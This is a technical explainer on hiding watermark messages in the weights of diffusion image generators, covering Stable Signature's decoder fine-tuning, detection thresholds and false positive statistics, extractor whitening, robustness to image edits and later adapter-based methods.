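# Watermark messages in the weights of fine-tuned diffusion models: methods, threat models and limits

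## What does it mean to put a watermark in an image generator's weights?

A digital watermark is information hidden in a picture, a recording or a text. People do not notice it, but a program designed to detect it can read it. Film studios watermark video so that they can trace a leaked copy to whoever received it, as Fernandez (2025) describes in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*. To add an in-model watermark to an image generator, the owner adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that every image it produces contains a short hidden message.

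A watermark gives a detector a deliberate mark to look for, so it doesn't have to rely on traces that generators leave by accident. Meta's *Stable Signature* (2023), a plain-language account of one in-model method, reports that the best trace-based detector its researchers knew of caught about half of edited generated images and wrongly flagged about one ordinary image in a hundred. On a platform that receives a billion images a day, that would mean about ten million false alarms daily. Detectors have changed since 2023, but Fernandez expects this approach to weaken as generators improve, because the traces fade.

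### One image, from noise to pixels

Many widely used image generators are latent diffusion models. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, mainly to save computation. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and one took about five days to make 50,000 images on a single high-end graphics processor.

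When a user types "a red bicycle against a brick wall", the program first draws an array of random numbers from a normal distribution. In Stable Diffusion, the best-known open model of this kind, the array for a 512-by-512 picture has 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each, or 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 in the finished picture. The denoising network uses a numerical encoding of the prompt to estimate the noise in the array. The program subtracts part of that estimate and runs the network again on the result, usually repeating this tens of times. The final array is the latent, a compressed description of the picture that places the bicycle and the wall but contains no pixels. The decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

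These parts come from separate training runs. An encoder and the decoder train together, with the encoder compressing real images and the decoder restoring them. With those two fixed, the denoising network trains on compressed images with known noise ε added. It learns by minimising ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖², the squared gap between the true noise and the network's estimate, where z_t is the noisy latent, t the step and y the prompt. Rombach and colleagues used a U-Net for this network, a convolutional design that processes the array at several resolutions; many later models use a transformer. Because the parts are separate, an owner can alter either the decoder or the denoising network without changing the other.

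A message can enter this process at three places.

The owner can put the watermark in the starting noise by replacing the purely random array with one that contains a pattern. Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, draw rings in the noise's Fourier transform, its breakdown into frequencies, and leave every weight unchanged. To check an image, the owner runs the diffusion backwards to estimate the noise it came from and looks for the rings. The pattern may slightly change what the image shows, such as how a bicycle stands, but the owner adds nothing to the finished image.

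To put a watermark in the weights, the owner retrains the decoder or the denoising network so that the message appears in generated images regardless of the noise or prompt. The user still draws ordinary noise and runs the ordinary program.

In output-side, or post-hoc, watermarking, separate software alters the pixels of the finished image after the decoder has run.

Papers divide these methods differently. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) uses the same three-way split, which it calls pre-processing, in-process and post-processing, but its middle category also includes methods that inject a signal during denoising. Fernandez instead classifies methods by whether the watermark is in the weights or comes from a changed generation procedure. An add-on to the decoder that receives the message as an input on each run therefore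 does not count as in-model, even though it is physically part of the decoder. Fernandez's distinction is more useful for models that anyone can download, because it reflects which watermarks the user can leave out.

### Why open weights make the choice matter

If a company keeps its model on its own servers, users cannot access any of the three places. Wen and colleagues assume this setup, in which the model owner generates images behind an interface and the adversary has only the images.

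Publishing the weights ends that arrangement, because the user now runs the program, draws the starting noise, and decides what happens after the decoder. The original Stable Diffusion release used an output-side watermark called Dct-Dwt, which hides bits in the picture's frequency components (Fernandez 2023, supplement to *The Stable Signature*). Removing it came down to "commenting out a single line in the source code", according to *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues). An output-side watermark that better survived cropping or compression would not have helped, because the user could still prevent it from being added. The number of images at stake was already large. Meta cites an estimate by Everypixel Journal that models from three open-source repositories had made more than 11 billion images.

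An in-model watermark has no such line to delete, so a user who wants to remove the message has to change the weights or work on the images afterwards. This protection assumes that no unmarked version of the same weights is in circulation, which is a problem for an owner who has already published one. Embedding the watermark also requires some training, whereas a pattern in the starting noise requires none.

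### Messages, extractors and measures of quality

The message is a string of bits, often 48, which allows about 280 trillion different messages. It might encode the identity of a model or a user, a date, or a policy label, according to *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, a survey by Cao, Li and colleagues (2025). Some watermarks, such as Tree-Ring, hold no message and only show whether their pattern is present.

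A neural network called the extractor recovers the message from an image. It outputs one number per bit, and the sign of each number determines whether the bit is 0 or 1. Owners usually keep the extractor private. Bit accuracy is the share of bits recovered correctly, so 45 correct bits out of 48 give 93.75%. On an unmarked image, the extractor's output will match any given message on about half the bits by chance, so the effective baseline is 50%. A statistical test determines how far above 50% the accuracy must be to count as evidence of a watermark.

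Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model, normally on little data, towards a new goal. Here the extractor should recover the message, and the pictures should stay close to what the original model would have made. Low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced for language models, is a variant that trains fewer numbers. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the thin matrices are four numbers wide, training changes 8,000 numbers instead of a million. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. The owner can also merge BA into W permanently, after which the model runs at its original speed. Users can't simply leave out a merged LoRA, as they could one that ships as a separate file or the watermarking line in Stable Diffusion's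 code.

Any watermark changes the pictures somewhat, and researchers report the change with a handful of standard measures:

- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the average pixel difference between a marked image and its unmarked counterpart in decibels, as −10·log₁₀ of the mean squared error on a 0-to-1 scale, with higher values meaning a closer match.
- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and local structure across the same pair, and reaches 1 when the two are identical.
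- FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares a whole set of generated images with a set of reference images, through statistics of the features a neural network finds in them, and lower is better.
- DreamSim is a learned distance between two images, tuned on people's judgements of which pictures look alike, and lower means more similar.

A PSNR of 30 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 3% of the pixel range. PSNR doesn't measure where the error falls, though, and a faint texture that vanishes in foliage may be visible in a clear sky. Cao and colleagues therefore do not accept numerical scores alone as proof that a watermark is invisible, and want people to look at examples too.

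### Detection, identification and ownership

Fernandez and colleagues describe the uses of an in-model watermark through Alice, who provides a model, and the users who receive copies of it, all called Bob. In detection, Alice checks whether her model made a given image, which requires only one message shared by all copies. In identification, she wants to know whose copy made it, so she must put a different message in each copy before handing it over, and later compare the message the extractor reads from the image with her list. Detection can flag an image her model didn't make or miss one it did. Identification can also lead Alice to accuse the wrong Bob when the image did come from one of her copies.

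Proving that somebody has stolen a model is a different task, because the disputed object is the model rather than a picture found online. Wen and colleagues warn against confusing the two tasks. *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues, 2020) describes two established techniques for proving theft. An owner can write a signature into the model's parameters, which only someone with access to the weights can inspect. Alternatively, the owner can train the model to respond unusually to a secret set of inputs, then query the suspect system without access to its weights.

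Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, applied the secret-input technique to Stable Diffusion. They fine-tuned the model so that the meaningless prompt "[V]" produced a chosen picture, such as a scannable QR code. The fine-tuning took about 15 minutes on four graphics processors, and the response to "[V]" identifies the model well enough. But the bicycle prompt still produces an ordinary picture with no message in it, so this method can't be used to trace that picture to its source.

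The two tasks overlap. If Alice's extractor reads her message in images from a rival's service, she has some reason to think the service runs on her weights, and Cao and colleagues describe the Stable Signature method as a way to protect intellectual property. But the message would only link the rival's model to a marked copy, without showing who was entitled to have that copy.

### From marked training sets to quick fine-tuning

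The first in-model watermarks came from watermarking the training images rather than editing the model. Yu and colleagues worked with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator that learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, misclassifies as real. They trained an encoder to hide messages in images and a matching extractor to read them. Then they hid the same 100-bit message in every image of a training set and trained the GAN on those images in the usual way. The images the GAN generated also contained the message, with a bit accuracy of at least 98% for every combination of model and dataset except one, which reached 93%.

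A watermark in the training images does not always carry over to the generated ones. When Yu and colleagues marked the training images with two conventional hiding techniques, which alter the coefficients of JPEG compression, the extractor recovered only 51% and 53% of the bits from the generated images, about what guessing would give. They suspect that a discriminator detects the kind of low-level pattern a neural encoder makes but not hand-designed ones, though they did not test this explanation. They also tried a more direct method, rewarding the generator during training for producing the message. On a dataset of celebrity faces, this gave 93% bit accuracy but made the images much worse, raising FID from 14.09 to 60.28, compared with 14.38 for the same GAN trained on marked images.

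In 2023, alongside their work on Stable Diffusion, Zhao and colleagues applied the training-set method to small diffusion models that produced pictures of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels and took no text prompts. With 64-bit messages, the extractor read 99.9% of the bits correctly on all the datasets they tried. The message reduced image quality more than it had with GANs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, FID rose from 1.97 without a message to 3.60 with 16 bits, 6.84 with 64 and 7.97 with 128. Bit accuracy also fell to 90.3% at 128 bits. Quality suffered less at the higher resolution, perhaps because larger pictures have more room to hide a message.

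Zhao and colleagues also tracked when the message forms. On a dataset of faces, bit accuracy was 50% at the second denoising step, 89% at the fifth and 99.9% at the eighteenth. They concluded that the message is mostly in fine detail. These small models had no separate decoder. In a latent diffusion model, the decoder produces much of the fine detail, so it is a natural place to look for a method that needs less compute.

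When the watermark came from marked training images, changing even one bit of the message meant marking the whole training set again and retraining the model. For the small diffusion models, each run used eight graphics processors and about 200 million training images. Fernandez and colleagues quote a training cost of about $600,000 for Stable Diffusion, so giving a thousand recipients a message each would have cost around $600 million. Paying for one run might be acceptable for detection with a single fixed message, but identification would need a run for every recipient, which is too expensive. Fernandez and colleagues instead fine-tuned only the decoder of an already trained model, which took about a minute per message on a single graphics processor.

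## How do a few dozen decoded bits identify the source of an image?

Suppose Alice finds a picture online, and 43 of the 48 bits her extractor decodes from it match the message in her model. If the image is marked, cropping and compression could easily have flipped the other five. An unrelated photograph would match on about 24 bits, though occasionally on many more. Alice needs a rule for how many matches are enough, and she needs to know how often that rule will be wrong.

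### Counting matching bits

For Stable Signature, the method that fine-tunes only the decoder, Fernandez and colleagues use a simple test. Alice flags the image if at least T of the 48 bits match her message. To choose T, she treats an unmarked image as 48 tosses of a fair coin, so that each bit matches with probability one half, whatever the other bits do. The false positive rate is the chance of T or more matches:

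FPR(T) = Σ C(48, i) / 2⁴⁸, summed over i from T to 48,

where C(48, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits match.

With T = 41, an image passes if its message differs from Alice's in at most seven places. Of the 281 trillion possible messages, 87,825,941 meet this condition, so the false positive rate is 3.1 in 10 million. At T = 40 the rate would be 1.7 in a million, so 41 is the lowest threshold that keeps it under one in a million. (The paper's formula uses "more than T", but its decision rule and thresholds both fit "at least T".) Alice's picture passes with 43 matches, and an unmarked image would match in at least 43 places only about seven times in a billion.

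On a platform that receives a billion unmarked images a day, a threshold of 41 matching bits would produce about 310 false alarms, and a threshold of 44 would produce fewer than one. The trace-based detector in the previous section would produce ten million.

Researchers usually calculate false-alarm rates rather than measure them, because measuring takes too many images. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) calculate that showing a rate is below one in a thousand takes 3,688 independent unmarked images without a single false alarm. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about 3.7 million. For this reason, *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 32 watermarking methods, also derives its detection thresholds from the coin-toss assumption. The calculated rates are therefore reliable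 only if the bits decoded from ordinary images behave like coin tosses.

### More recipients, higher thresholds

If Alice has given N recipients a message each, she compares the extracted bits with all N messages and attributes the image to the recipient with the most matches, provided that count reaches T. Each comparison gives an unmarked image another chance to match by luck, so the overall rate is

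FPR(T, N) = 1 − (1 − FPR(T))ᴺ ≈ N × FPR(T).

With 1,000 recipients, keeping the overall false positive rate below one in a million requires a rate below one in a billion for each comparison. A threshold of T = 44 matching bits meets this requirement, with a rate of 7.6 in 10 billion. With 100,000 recipients, the threshold rises to 46, with a rate of 4.2 in a trillion. An image can have up to seven wrong bits and still match when there is one message to check, but only two when there are 100,000.

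The strict threshold also protects other recipients from being wrongly identified. If their messages are random, an image from one recipient's copy matches another recipient's message about as well as an unmarked photograph would. Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 copies and generated 100 images with each, and the test never attributed an image to the wrong recipient. To simulate more recipients, they added random messages for imaginary ones who had generated no images, so their results for 100,000 recipients are partly extrapolation.

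A detector that accepts any valid message is much more likely to flag unmarked images than one that compares against a list of known messages. TrustMark, an output-side watermark, has an error-correcting decoder that reports a watermark whenever it can repair the extracted bits into a valid codeword. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran its four variants on 85 unmarked images, each in four versions. Depending on the variant, the decoder reported a watermark in at least one version of 5.9% to 15.3% of the images. When they instead required 74 of the 100 transmitted bits to match one expected message, none of the images passed.

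### How many marked images pass

Raising the threshold also makes Alice miss more of her own images. At T = 44, which gives a false positive rate of one in a billion, Fernandez and colleagues report detecting 99% of unedited images and 84% of images cropped to a tenth of their area. Detection falls to 65% after a combined edit (a crop to half the area, a brightness increase and JPEG compression). They report identifying the correct recipient among 100,000 for 98% of unedited images and 40% of images after the combined edit.

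Average bit accuracy after the combined edit is 92%, or 3.8 wrong bits per image. If each bit failed independently with probability 8%, the binomial formula would give the share of images that pass each threshold. The table compares those shares with the reported ones and with the shares in a made-up case where half the images have 96% accuracy and half have 88%.

| Threshold | Use | Independent errors, 92% | Half at 96%, half at 88% | Reported |
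|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | One message, rate below one in a million | 96% | 89% | not given |
| 44 | One message, rate below one in a billion | 66% | 63% | 65% |
| 46 | 100,000 recipients, overall rate below one in a million | 25% | 38% | 40% |

The independent model fits at 44 matching bits but predicts far too few images at 46. Rounding does not explain the gap, because even an accuracy of 92.5% would raise the prediction only to 29%. Having the same weaker bits in every image would not explain it either, because with the same average accuracy, images with two or fewer errors would be rarer.

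The more likely explanation is that errors cluster by image, with some images keeping nearly all their bits and others losing many. An image has to do better than average to pass a threshold of 46, so a wider spread raises the pass rate. At 41, an image only has to avoid doing much worse than average, so a wider spread lowers the pass rate. The spread has little effect at 44, which allows four errors, close to the average of 3.8. The 96/88 split is one spread that fits, but the published averages aren't enough to determine the true one.

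The other reported results also suggest that bit errors cluster in certain images. Cropped images have 95% bit accuracy. If errors were independent, 91% of these images would pass the test with at least 44 matching bits, but the reported figure is 84%. Unedited images have 99% bit accuracy, and independent errors would make the test miss about one in 8,000, but it misses about one in 100. Fernandez and colleagues attribute most of the errors in unedited images to very uniform pictures, which are hard to watermark, and their supplement adds that the message can't be read from a crop of blue sky. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured a similar pattern in PixelSeal, an output-side watermark with 256 bits. After JPEG compression, at one strength setting, they recovered 98.8% of the bits and the whole message from 32% of images, whereas independent errors would have left only about 5% of messages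 intact.

Clustering also affects how much extra images help. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that identifying the source of 40% of images may still deter misuse, since Bob would be identified about 80% of the time if he generated three images. That calculation (1 − 0.6³, or 78%) assumes the three results are independent, so it is too optimistic if Bob makes only flat logos or if the images are edited copies of one picture.

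### When ordinary images are not like coin tosses

An extractor's outputs on unmarked images can be biased or correlated, and either can raise the false positive rate. If one output is 1 on 95% of unmarked images, a message with a 1 in that position will match there 95% of the time. Now suppose the 48 outputs came in 24 identical pairs, and Alice's message also had equal bits in each pair. An unmarked image would then need to match only 21 of the 24 pairs, each a coin toss, to pass the threshold of 41. The false positive rate would be 1.4 in 10,000, more than 400 times what the formula gives.

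Fernandez and colleagues found both problems in their extractor, including one bit that really did average 0.95 on unmarked images. Changes to the training loss did not fix them, so they whitened the outputs. After training the extractor, they ran it on unmarked photographs and recorded the mean of its outputs, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ = UΛUᵀ, which describes how the outputs vary together. They then added a fixed linear layer that turns each raw output vector x into

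y = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ).

Subtracting μ removes the average bias towards 0 or 1. Multiplying by Uᵀ mixes the outputs into new, uncorrelated ones, and Λ^(−1/2) gives them the same variance. The signs of y are the decoded bits. The decoder is then fine-tuned using this whitened extractor.

Whitening makes the outputs more like fair coin tosses, but imperfectly, since uncorrelated numbers can still have dependent signs. On 5,000 images from an unmarked generator, the most biased bit averaged 0.68 after whitening, compared with 0.52 in a simulation of fair coins. Fernandez and colleagues suspect this is because generated images differ from the photographs they used to compute the whitening layer.

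One test of the formula for the false positive rate compared 1.4 million unmarked ImageNet photographs with ten random messages. The average rate followed the formula closely and fell slightly below it for rates under one in a million. *LaWa* (2024), which also hides 48 bits during generation, reports a similar check in which the rate averaged over 100 random messages was below the theoretical one for every threshold above 33.

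These checks are easier to pass than they look because they average over messages. Suppose Alice draws her message with fair coin tosses. Each bit of it then matches the bit the extractor reads from a given unmarked image with probability one half, however biased the extractor is. The formula is therefore exact on average over all the messages she might have drawn. But for detection she draws one message and uses it on every image. If that message agrees with the bits the extractor tends to read from unmarked images, the false alarms recur for as long as she uses it.

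Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models*, tested this on a million unmarked images. They used the Stable Signature extractor without whitening and the output-side extractors of TrustMark and Video Seal, and scored the angle between the outputs and the message instead of counting bits. With ten random messages, the false positive rates appeared to match the theory for all three extractors. With a message chosen to follow each extractor's bias, the measured rate was about one in 100 when the theoretical rate was one in a million. After whitening, the measured and theoretical rates agreed even for the worst message, on two collections of a million images each. This is better evidence for whitening than the averaged checks, but it only covers false positive rates down to about one in a million.

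The rate of 4.2 in a trillion for 100,000 recipients is far too low for any such test to verify. It is still reasonable to use for tracing, because the randomness can come from the messages. Gesny and colleagues note that this calculation suits tracing, where each user gets a randomly drawn key. A fixed detection message doesn't supply that randomness, so detection depends more heavily on whitening.

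### Why average bit accuracy is a poor measure

Many papers report average bit accuracy as their main result. *OSI* (2026), a paper on reading watermarks from the starting noise, justifies this by pointing out that detection applies a threshold to bit accuracy, so the detection rate rises with it. That is true of a single image, but two sets of images with the same average can have very different detection rates. Suppose every image in one set has 44 of 48 bits correct, while in another set 84% of images have every bit correct and the other 16% are at chance, with about half correct. Both sets average about 92%, but at a threshold of 46 correct bits, no image in the first set passes and 84% of those in the second do.

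Comparisons between methods with different message lengths are even less reliable. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested two output-side watermarks after JPEG compression, setting each detection threshold to keep the false positive rate below one in a million. Watermark Anything, with 32 bits, had 99.4% bit accuracy, and 97.6% of its images passed the threshold. Video Seal at its weakest setting, with 256 bits, had 88.7% bit accuracy, but all of its images passed.

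Bit accuracy on marked images also doesn't show how often unmarked images pass the test. Fernandez and colleagues found that the output-side method HiDDeN had 98% bit accuracy after the combined edit, against 92% for Stable Signature. But they had not whitened HiDDeN's extractor, so the formula did not guarantee its false positive rate. *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* (2024) likewise cautions against relying on bit accuracy alone. A more useful result is the share of marked images that pass at a stated false positive rate, along with evidence that the rate holds for the message in use.

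### Message length and the number of recipients

Longer messages tolerate a larger share of errors because random bits are less likely to match a high share of a longer message. To keep the rate of chance matches below one in a million, Kazempourradi and colleagues require 30 matching bits out of 32 (94%), 74 out of 100 (74%), or 167 out of 256 (65%). The 48-bit threshold of 41 (85%) falls between the first two. With 16 bits, no threshold achieves this rate, since even a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 tries.

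For the same reason, Alice can use only a small fraction of the 281 trillion messages that 48 bits allow. If she keeps the overall rate below one in a million and accepts up to two wrong bits, she can serve about 239,000 recipients. Accepting only one wrong bit raises the limit to 5.7 million. Requiring a perfect match raises it to about 281 million, but she would then miss most edited images.

With a 64-bit message and 100,000 recipients, the threshold is 58 matching bits, which allows six wrong bits instead of the two allowed with 48 bits. At 92% bit accuracy with independent errors, 75% of images would meet the threshold, compared with 25% for a 48-bit message.

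Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, used 64 bits and the equivalent of this threshold for 100,000 simulated users of a hosted service. With HiDDeN and unedited images from Stable Diffusion, they attributed 99.8% of images to the right user on average. They also tried to make each new user's message as different as possible from the existing ones, using an approximate search because finding the best choice is computationally intractable in general. After mild JPEG compression, these messages gave better results than random ones for the users with the worst results. Among 100,000 random 48-bit messages, about four pairs would be near-duplicates, differing in four bits or fewer. Recipients who combine their copies are a separate problem, which requires specially designed codes.

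A longer message allows more recipients only if the generator can embed it and the extractor can still read most of it after ordinary edits. Jiang and colleagues saw average detection and attribution fall slightly when they lengthened HiDDeN's message from 64 to 80 bits. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, ChunkySeal, an output-side watermark with 1,024 bits, averaged 93% bit accuracy after JPEG compression, but only 79% on a set of small photographs.

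## How is a message trained into the image decoder?

In Stable Signature, the owner fine-tunes only the decoder and leaves the denoising network unchanged. Training the decoder to hide a message requires a way to read the message from each image and measure the error, so Fernandez and colleagues first train an extractor network. They then fine-tune the decoder until the extractor reads the chosen message from the decoder's images.

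### Training the extractor

The extractor trains together with an embedder, a network that hides a message in an existing photograph. Both come from a simplified version of the output-side method HiDDeN. At each training step, the embedder takes a photograph x_o and a random 48-bit message, and produces a pattern δ of the same size as the photograph. The marked image is

x_w = x_o + αδ,

where α controls the strength of the pattern and equals 0.3 in the final version. The program edits the marked image, and the extractor tries to read the message from the edited copy. Both networks then adjust their weights to reduce the errors. Over many steps, the embedder settles on patterns that survive the edits and the extractor learns to read them.

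To simulate edits, the program crops the image, resizes it or leaves it alone, and half the time it also applies JPEG compression at quality 50 or 80, according to the supplement by Fernandez and colleagues. JPEG compression rounds numbers, which gives the networks no useful signal about which way to adjust. The program therefore gives the extractor the compressed image but calculates the adjustments as if the compression had not happened.

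This training takes about a day on eight graphics processors, and Alice only has to do it once. She then whitens the extractor's outputs and discards the embedder. Because nobody will look at the embedder's images, Fernandez and colleagues drop the loss terms that normally make its pattern hard to see. They limit only the pattern's strength. A stronger pattern is easier to read and can carry a longer message.

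The embedder still affects the result after Alice has discarded it. In short experiments with 16-bit messages, Fernandez and colleagues trained one embedder and extractor with a very faint pattern (α = 0.05), and the extractor could read only 62% of the bits in the embedder's images. But a decoder fine-tuned against this extractor produced images with 96% bit accuracy, which fell to 69% after the combined edit. With a very strong pattern (α = 0.8), accuracy on the decoder's images was 98% before the edit and 86% after it. Results for the strengths in between were uneven, so the experiments don't identify a best value. They do show that fine-tuning against a weak extractor can produce a message that is readable in unedited images but doesn't survive editing.

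### Fine-tuning the decoder

Alice now fixes one message m for the decoder to hide. At each step, the model's own encoder compresses an ordinary image into a latent z, and two decoders turn that latent back into pixels. The original decoder D, which stays unchanged, gives the unmarked image x′_o = D(z). The copy that Alice is fine-tuning, D_m, gives x′ = D_m(z). The extractor, also unchanged, reads x′ and outputs 48 numbers m′. The program adjusts D_m to minimise

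L = L_m + λ_i L_i.

The message loss L_m is

L_m = −Σ [m_i log σ(m′_i) + (1 − m_i) log(1 − σ(m′_i))],

summed over the 48 bits, where σ turns each output into a probability that the bit is 1. If a bit should be 1 and the extractor gives it a probability of 0.9, that bit adds 0.11 to the loss. At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.1 it adds 2.3, so the bits that the extractor confidently misreads have the most influence.

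The image loss L_i measures how different x′ looks from x′_o, the original decoder's output. Using this output instead of the photograph as the reference means that the loss counts only what the watermark has changed, not detail already lost in compression. Fernandez and colleagues use a measure called Watson-VGG, which gives less weight to changes where brightness or texture makes them harder to see. They also tried mean squared error, which weights all pixels equally. It gave a higher PSNR, but the images were blurry and had more visible artefacts.

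The weight λ_i, 0.2 by default, balances the message loss against the image loss. The image loss keeps the decoder from ruining the picture while embedding a message the extractor can read. It is lowest when the decoder is unchanged, so the message loss is needed to train the message in.

The one-minute fine-tuning consists of 100 steps with four images each, or 400 images. This is probably enough because the decoder already makes good images and only has to learn one fixed message. Alice can reuse the same extractor for other messages, so fine-tuning a thousand decoders, one for each recipient, would take about 17 hours.

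### How well the message survives edits

Fernandez and colleagues tested the method on their own text-to-image model, which has 2.2 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the decoder for ten different messages and generated 1,000 images with each, using captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs. Average bit accuracy was 99% on unedited images, 95% after a crop to a tenth of the area, 92% after the combined edit and 88% after JPEG compression at quality 50. Added text and changes in saturation or sharpness made almost no difference.

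Two other groups have since tested Stable Signature as a baseline for their own methods. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AquaLoRA*, generated 1,000 images from 100 prompts, and Zhang and Zeng (2026), in *MSAT-LDM*, used Stable Diffusion 1.5. The strength of the edits differs between the three papers, so the columns below are only roughly comparable.

| Edit | Fernandez and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Zhang and Zeng |
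|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Crop | 95% | 97% | not given |
| Brightness or colour | 97% to 99% | 96% | 92% to 94% |
| JPEG compression | 88% | 86% | 88% |
| Blur or median filter | 94% | 91% | 78% |
| Random noise | not given | 72% | 93% |

The results for JPEG compression agree closely, while those for blur and noise vary a lot, presumably because the edits differ in strength. Feng and colleagues also report detection rates of 99% after cropping, 83% after JPEG compression and 35% after noise, at a false positive rate of one in a million. At 72% accuracy, an average image has more than 13 wrong bits, but a threshold of 41 matching bits allows only seven. About a third of the noisy images still pass, which is further evidence that errors cluster in certain images.

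The decoder acquires this robustness even though its own fine-tuning includes no simulated edits. To find the source, Fernandez and colleagues trained extractors with and without such edits, using 16-bit messages and small images, and then fine-tuned a decoder against each extractor.

| Edit to the generated image | Extractor trained without edits | Extractor trained with edits |
|---|---|---|
| Crop to 10% | 100% | 100% |
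| Brightness doubled | 99% | 99% |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 56% | 99% |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 50% | 90% |
| Resizing to 70% | 48% | 91% |

The message can still be read after cropping or brightness changes, whether or not the extractor was trained on edited images. Without that training, though, reading it after rotation, compression or resizing is little better than guessing. An extractor trained on edited images responds mainly to patterns that survive those edits, so the decoder can reduce the message loss only by producing such patterns.

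The decoder doesn't always inherit all of the embedder's robustness. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026) used Stable Signature's loss on a different latent diffusion model and got at most 78% bit accuracy after combined edits, compared with 84% for the embedder's own images. The decoder's accuracy rose to 91% when they also trained it to copy those images.

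### Image quality and its price

With the default settings, images from the marked decoder have an average PSNR of about 30 decibels and an SSIM of 0.89, measured against what the original decoder makes from the same latents. FID hardly changes with the watermark, improving by 0.3 to 19.6 on COCO captions. The method also works for other tasks that use the same decoder. FID is unchanged when the model enlarges small images and rises by 0.6 when it fills in missing parts of photographs.

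Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that thirty decibels is low for an invisible watermark. They argue that this matters less for a generated image than for an existing photograph, because the user has no unmarked version to compare it with, so the image only has to look natural by itself. They found the difference in their examples very hard to see, even for a trained eye.

Alice can make the message more robust by lowering λ_i, but this reduces image quality. The table gives the PSNR and bit accuracy that Fernandez and colleagues measured on 1,000 images per setting, along with the equivalent pixel error and the average number of wrong bits.

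| Weight λ_i | PSNR (dB) | Typical pixel error | Bit accuracy after combined edit | Wrong bits out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 31.4 | 2.7% | 85% | 7.2 |
| 0.4 | 30.6 | 3.0% | 88% | 5.8 |
| 0.2 | 29.7 | 3.3% | 90% | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 28.5 | 3.8% | 92% | 3.8 |
| 0.05 | 26.8 | 4.6% | 94% | 2.9 |
| 0.025 | 24.6 | 5.9% | 95% | 2.4 |

(The default weight of 0.2 gives slightly lower figures here than in the main test.)

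Halving the weight from 0.8 to 0.4 removes 1.4 wrong bits and lowers image quality by only 0.8 decibels, whereas halving it from 0.05 to 0.025 removes only half a bit and lowers quality by 2.2 decibels. Small differences in accuracy in the upper rows matter for detection, because a threshold of 41 allows seven wrong bits and the average edited image at a weight of 0.8 has slightly more. At the low-weight end, Fernandez and colleagues report that artefacts, mostly in textured areas, become a problem at around 25 decibels.

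### Plain backgrounds and partly generated images

The marked decoder learns to put its changes in textured areas, such as foliage or fur, and to leave uniform backgrounds almost untouched, because the image loss penalises a faint pattern more heavily on a smooth wall than in grass. This makes the watermark hard to see, but it also leaves very little of it in uniform pictures and crops of blue sky, where the message is hard to decode.

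Inpainting, in which the model fills in a selected part of an existing picture, can also weaken the message. If the program uses the decoder's output for the whole picture, including the parts the user didn't want to change, all of the pixels come from the marked decoder and bit accuracy is 99%. If the program instead pastes the original pixels back everywhere outside the filled area, it preserves the rest of the picture exactly but erases the message there.

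In tests by Fernandez and colleagues, the filled area covered 1% to 50% of the picture and averaged 27%. Bit accuracy was 89% with the original pixels pasted back and 78% after the combined edit. At 78%, more than ten bits are wrong, so an average image would not pass a threshold of 41 correct bits.

Some of the gap may come from very small fills, but the rest probably comes from the extractor's design. Its last stages average its responses over the whole picture, so unmarked pixels dilute the message. It was also trained on crops but not on partly marked pictures. The smaller marked area can't explain the whole gap, since a crop that keeps a tenth of a fully generated image still gives 95%, and every pixel in that crop came from the marked decoder.

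### Adding a module to the decoder

Stable Signature fine-tunes weights throughout the decoder to embed one fixed message. *WMAdapter* (Ci, Song and colleagues, 2025) leaves the original decoder intact and attaches a small module to it. The module takes a message and information about the picture the decoder is producing, and adds a watermark suited to that picture. The owner trains the module once and can then assign each user a different message without retraining it.

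An earlier version of the paper, *WMAdapter* (2024), already prioritised image quality. In the 2025 version, Ci and colleagues add a further fine-tuning step to suppress visible artefacts. They report superior image quality but only competitive watermark robustness. The clearest gain for the owner is that one module works for every message.

Zhang and Zeng's MSAT-LDM also uses a separate module, and addresses a mismatch in how Stable Signature trains. During fine-tuning, the decoder receives latents that the encoder made from real images. In use, it receives latents from the denoising network, which may differ systematically. Zhang and Zeng derive an upper bound on the average error in use:

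error in use ≤ training error + sampling term + K × W₁.

The sampling term shrinks as the number of training examples grows. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart the two collections of latents are. K limits how fast the error can change from one latent to another. To reduce W₁, the module is trained on 30,000 latents that the diffusion model generates from an empty prompt.

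In Zhang and Zeng's tests, MSAT-LDM had a PSNR of 40.6 decibels and an average bit accuracy of 99% over seven kinds of edit, compared with 29.2 decibels and 90% for Stable Signature. The different latents may explain only part of this large improvement, because Zhang and Zeng also trained their extractor with seven kinds of simulated edit and added a component that corrects changes of perspective. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a large W₁ does not prove that the mismatch caused Stable Signature's errors.

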